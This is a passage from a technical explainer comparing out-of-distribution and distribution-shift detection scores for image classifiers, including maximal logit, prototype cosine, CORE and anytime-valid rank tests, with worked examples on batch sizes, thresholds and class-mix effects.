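Softmax probability is the best of the three at finding errors, but it often confuses mislabelled known images with OOD ones. GRAM can't find errors, but it separates OOD images equally well from correctly labelled and mislabelled known images. The maximal logit is one of the detectors that use only the network's outputs, and these lost the most performance on mislabelled images.

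If the only worry is a dirty lens, a direct measure of image sharpness or noise may work better than any classifier score, because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned to recognise.

### Choosing a score for a particular classifier

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on two networks, a convolutional VGG-13 and a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used CLIP features to group six OOD datasets as near, mid or far from the training data, then identified the scores statistically tied for first in each group. They call the distance from the training data "shift severity", but it mainly reflects differences in content between datasets, not levels of corruption.

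| Task | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors on known classes | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near OOD | Maximal logit, energy | No clear leader |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual scores |

CTM is the maximal cosine similarity to a class prototype. fDBD measures distances from the feature vector to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the image's similarity to neighbouring training images. The reconstruction and residual scores measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

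On the VGG-13, the maximal logit is the better choice for unknown classes close to the known ones, but the prototype cosine improves relative to it as the content becomes more different. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect this pattern with neural collapse. The VGG-13's class means were closely aligned with its weight vectors, with a misalignment of 0.03 to 0.13, where 0 is perfect alignment. The transformers, which did not show the pattern, had a misalignment of 0.85 to 1.27.

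CTM's good results didn't carry over to large classifiers either. Across 47 networks trained on ImageNet, CTM fell short of the best score for the same network and dataset by an average of 7.82, compared with 4.64 for NNGuide, the best single choice. On the two near datasets, its average shortfall was 14.93, compared with 2.80 for a score based on the entropy of the probabilities. These results are much less encouraging than the ResNet-50 results of Nguyen and colleagues.

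The same study tried to predict which scores would work well from the geometry of a network's features, without any OOD data. The predictor selected about eight scores per ImageNet network, and the best of them had an average shortfall of 1.05. But eight scores drawn at random did almost as well, at 1.25. Both figures are for the best of the eight, and identifying it takes labelled examples. It probably makes sense to compute several scores in one run and compare them on the classifier's own test cases.

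Krumpl and colleagues also found that no detector was best for every training recipe, even with the same architecture and training images. The combination of recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Several detectors achieved their best results with the original ResNet-50 recipe, which researchers usually use when developing detectors.

Modern training methods can also make the maximal logit less reliable. MixUp and CutMix, which blend or splice training images, narrowed the range of maximal logits, so the scores of known and OOD images overlapped more. For networks trained this way, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or a separate evaluation. They did not test the prototype cosine.

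### Single images or batches

A batch reveals small shifts because averaging cancels differences between images. Suppose the operator accepts a 1% false-alarm rate and wants a 90% chance of noticing a shift. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, and the shift lowers their mean by d standard deviations without changing their spread, a batch needs

n = ((2.33 + 1.28) / d)²

images, where 2.33 and 1.28 are the 99% and 90% points of the standard normal distribution. The next table applies this to the earlier invented example, in which the mean score falls from 18 to 10 and the standard deviation is 5.

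| Severity | Drop in standard deviations | Single images caught | Batch size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.7% | 326 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.4% | 53 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6% | 21 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 13% | 10 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 23% | 6 |

At severity 1, an alarm on single images goes off hardly more often than on clean ones, while a batch of 326 images usually catches the shift. These figures depend heavily on the images being independent. If every pair of frames in a batch has a correlation of 0.1 because they show the same street, 326 frames give only about as much information as ten independent ones, and adding more barely helps. Sampling frames from different times and places is better than using every frame of one video.

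Averaging scores over a batch is a poor way to find rare unknown objects. If 1% of the images show unknown classes and score 1.6 standard deviations lower, the average falls by only 0.016 standard deviations, and detecting that drop would take a batch of about 51,000 images. An alarm for unknown objects should therefore use the scores of single images, while an alarm for a slowly fogging lens should use batch averages.

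### A test that runs continuously

An operator who checks the average every hour will eventually see a false alarm, because every check adds another chance of one. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, such as 5%, however long the test runs. Their method compares each new score with a fixed set of n clean scores:

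1. Sort the clean scores. They divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 gaps, including the two open ends.
2. Before each new image arrives, calculate the probability that its score will land in each gap if nothing has changed. For image number t this is (1 + N) / (n + t), where N is the number of earlier new images in that gap.
3. Place a bet on whether the score will land higher or lower than these probabilities imply, using earlier images to choose the direction and size.
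4. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by the result of each bet. Raise the alarm if it reaches 20.

With no shift, the expected wealth stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The formula in step 2 accounts for the repeated use of the same clean images. For example, four clean scores create five gaps, and the first new score has a 20% chance of landing in each. If it lands in the top gap, the chance that the second new score also lands there rises to 33%, because that gap may be wide.

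Kuang and Xia tested this on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-20. Their score was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is higher when the probability is spread over more classes. They used 20, 30 or 50 clean images and a stream of 5,000 corrupted ones. The table shows how many corrupted images it took for 80% of the tests to raise an alarm at severity 5, across all 15 corruption types.

| Clean images | Rank test | Rank test that also checks spread | Older test with a growing reference set |
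|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 |

The older test adds each new image to its reference set, so corrupted images soon become part of its baseline. The version that also checks spread is slightly slower here, but it detects shifts that leave scores equally likely to rise or fall. In simulations with three such shifts, it almost always detected them within 1,000 observations, while the basic rank test almost never did. That could matter under noise, which might raise some images' scores and lower others.

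Detection should take longer at lower severities. Kuang and Xia report this as curves rather than waiting times. In their theory, the number of images needed grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between 0.5 and the score's AUROC for separating clean from shifted images. In the invented example above, the AUROC is 0.87 at severity 5 and 0.56 at severity 1, so Δ falls from 0.37 to 0.06. Detection at severity 1 would take about 38 times as many images as at severity 5.

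A longer stream can't fully make up for a small clean sample. For a normally distributed score whose mean moves by μ standard deviations, Kuang and Xia proved that no test with a 5% false-alarm limit for every possible score distribution can detect the shift with a probability above

Φ(√n |μ| − 1.645)

With μ = 0.2, the drop at severity 1 in the example, this ceiling is 41% for 50 clean images and 99.8% for 500, however long the stream runs. Fifty clean images were enough for the harshest corruptions but could easily be too few for mild ones.

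The rank test also reacts more slowly after a long period without shift. In a simulation with 1,000 clean scores and a shift of two standard deviations, it took 11 observations to reach 80% detection when the shift was present from the start, and 113 when about 4,000 normal observations came first. An operator can restart the test regularly, but each restart carries a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

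### Changes in the class mix

The average score can also change because the mix of objects in front of the camera changes. Suppose clean images of cars average 20 and clean images of bicycles average 14. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 17, but if 80% of the objects are bicycles, it falls to 15.2. A test on the average or on ranks may then raise an alarm even though the images are as sharp as before. The alarm is correct in that the stream differs from the clean sample, but cleaning the lens won't bring the average back up.

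One correction is to average the scores within each predicted class and weight these averages by the original class shares. In the example, this gives (20 + 14) / 2 = 17, so the change disappears. The correction can fail when corruption alters the predictions. If blur makes the classifier label many cars as bicycles, both averages change for reasons that have little to do with the mix. Operators should therefore track the predicted class shares alongside the score and inspect some images whenever both change. With a fixed camera, they could also photograph the same reference scene every day, which keeps the mix constant.

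### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold for single images is a low percentile of the clean scores. A threshold at the first percentile gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%, or 100 false alarms a day for a camera that takes 10,000 pictures a day. If the percentile is estimated from 1,000 clean images, only ten lie below it, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.8%.

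For the prototype cosine, the threshold isn't the only estimate, because the prototypes come from a finite sample of training images too. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how much a different sample would change a detector's verdicts. They kept the network's features fixed, redrew the reference images of each class 200 times with replacement, and recorded the standard deviation T of each test image's score. If s is the score and t the threshold, the probability that another sample would reverse the verdict is about

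Φ(−|s − t| / T)

Their score was the distance to the nearest class mean, with a penalty for images close to the overall mean. If we ignore the penalty, T is approximately σ/√n, where σ is the spread of the class's features in the direction of the test image and n is the number of reference images in that class. If σ is 2 and the score is 0.1 from the threshold, the verdict has a 40% chance of reversing with 25 reference images, 16% with 400 and 4% with 1,300.

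Rare classes are therefore the least reliable. In DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, the reference classes ranged from 80 to 4,693 images. If the classes had equal spread, T would be 7.7 times as large for the smallest class as for the largest. When Lee and Kang replaced the individual class sizes with their average, their formula explained 28% of the variation in T, down from 92%.

For 9 of the 11 standard scores in the study, images with the most extreme OOD values had the most stable verdicts, because images far from the training data tended to lie in directions where the class features vary little. A reviewer with limited time should look first at images whose scores are close to the threshold relative to T.

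Lee and Kang's formula applies to distances, not cosines, but resampling works for both. With stored training features, an operator can resample each class, recompute the prototypes and count how many validation images change sides. This resampling doesn't affect the maximal logit of a trained network. Measuring how much that logit depends on the training sample would require retraining at least the final layer.

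The operator should test the finished threshold on unfamiliar corruptions. Sabour and colleagues train their own method on 14 of the 15 corruption types and test it on the one left out, repeating this for each type. The operator can test a monitor the same way, preferably leaving out all three types of noise together. The test should include harmless changes, such as slightly brighter light, and the operator should record detections and false alarms separately for each type.

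Any change to the classifier calls for a new threshold, including changes made by test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network to the images it receives after deployment. In one comparison by Sabour and colleagues, an adaptation method called PEA raised a transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 55.5% to 64.5%. But it also raised the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 11.5% to 33.4%.

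### Signals beyond the two simple scores

Sabour and colleagues also study a signal that neither simple score uses, the path an image's features take through the network. After each block of a transformer, they average the features of all the image patches into one vector. One measure divides the average length of the steps between successive vectors by the straight-line distance from the first vector to the last. Two steps of lengths 3 and 4 give 3.5/7 = 0.5 if they point in the same direction and 3.5/5 = 0.7 if they form a right angle, so a winding path has a higher value. A second measure uses angles instead of lengths.

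In every network tested, these measures separated clean from corrupted images better as severity rose. Computing them doesn't require the clean original, so they could run on a live camera. Drift is a promising sign of lost accuracy because it correlates with error on ImageNet-C, as described earlier. However, the paper's main comparisons are with other adaptation methods, so they don't establish whether drift tracks severity or error better than the maximal logit or the prototype cosine on the same images.

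Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, start from the final layer and recover what a single logit leaves out. They split the feature vector z into a part along the predicted class's weight vector w and a residual at right angles to it:

z = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w + residual

Only the first part affects the predicted class's logit. The residuals of a class's training images tend to point in a common direction, so CORE computes the cosine between a new image's residual and that direction. It then uses training data to standardise this cosine and the energy score, and adds the two. In the example below, the weight vector is (1, 0, 0), the bias is zero and the class prototype is (4, 3, 0).

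| Image | Features | Logit | Residual | Residual cosine | Prototype cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | (4, 3, 0) | 4 | (0, 3, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unknown | (4, 0, 3) | 4 | (0, 0, 3) | 0.00 | 0.64 |

The part that both images share reduces the difference in prototype cosine but not in residual cosine.

CORE had a higher average AUROC than the maximal logit in all five combinations of network and training data, by 1.9 to 5.5 points. Its overall average was 84.9, compared with 81.0 for the maximal logit. About 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the residual directions on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues argue that the two parts of the score fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular components. That seems too strong, since perpendicular components can still vary together, and the two parts had correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 in the cases Yang and colleagues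 examined.

The comparison with the prototype cosine is less clear. The paper describes two of its baselines, CoP and CoRP, as cosine similarities to class prototypes but attributes them to a paper on kernel principal component analysis, so it is uncertain whether either is the maximal prototype cosine. CoP averaged 72.2 and CoRP averaged 79.9. All the OOD datasets tested unfamiliar content rather than corruption, so these results don't show whether CORE falls steadily from severity 1 to severity 5.

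Two methods from earlier sections suit more specialised needs. DART is useful for unknown objects in a corrupted stream, and DISC for identifying the kind of shift.

### Matching the score to the purpose

The table lists a reasonable first choice for each purpose. The evidence for these choices often comes from a related score or a smaller dataset, so each choice needs the check in the last column.

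| Purpose | First choice | Evidence | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a gradual loss of image quality | Rank test on softmax entropy, with the maximal logit as an alternative | Kuang and Xia detected severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C after about 20 images, using entropy only | Mild corruptions of each type, and a changed class mix without corruption |
| Find images the classifier mislabels | Largest softmax probability, image by image | It led GRAM and nearest neighbours in the tests by Krumpl and colleagues | Error rate above and below the threshold on labelled local images |
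| Find unknown classes close to the known ones | Maximal logit or energy on a convolutional network | Leading scores for near OOD on VGG-13 in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | The lookalikes most likely to appear in practice |
| Find very different content | Prototype cosine on a convolutional network | Among the leaders for mid and far OOD on VGG-13, but weak across 47 ImageNet networks | The maximal logit on the same images, and verdicts after resampling the prototypes |
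| Find unknown classes with an ImageNet transformer | CORE | Higher average AUROC than the maximal logit on both transformers tested by Yang and colleagues | False alarms on corrupted images of known classes |
| Estimate which corruptions do more harm | Hidden-trajectory drift, as an experiment | Correlation with error on ImageNet-C in Sabour and colleagues | Both simple scores on the same images, with severity averages removed |
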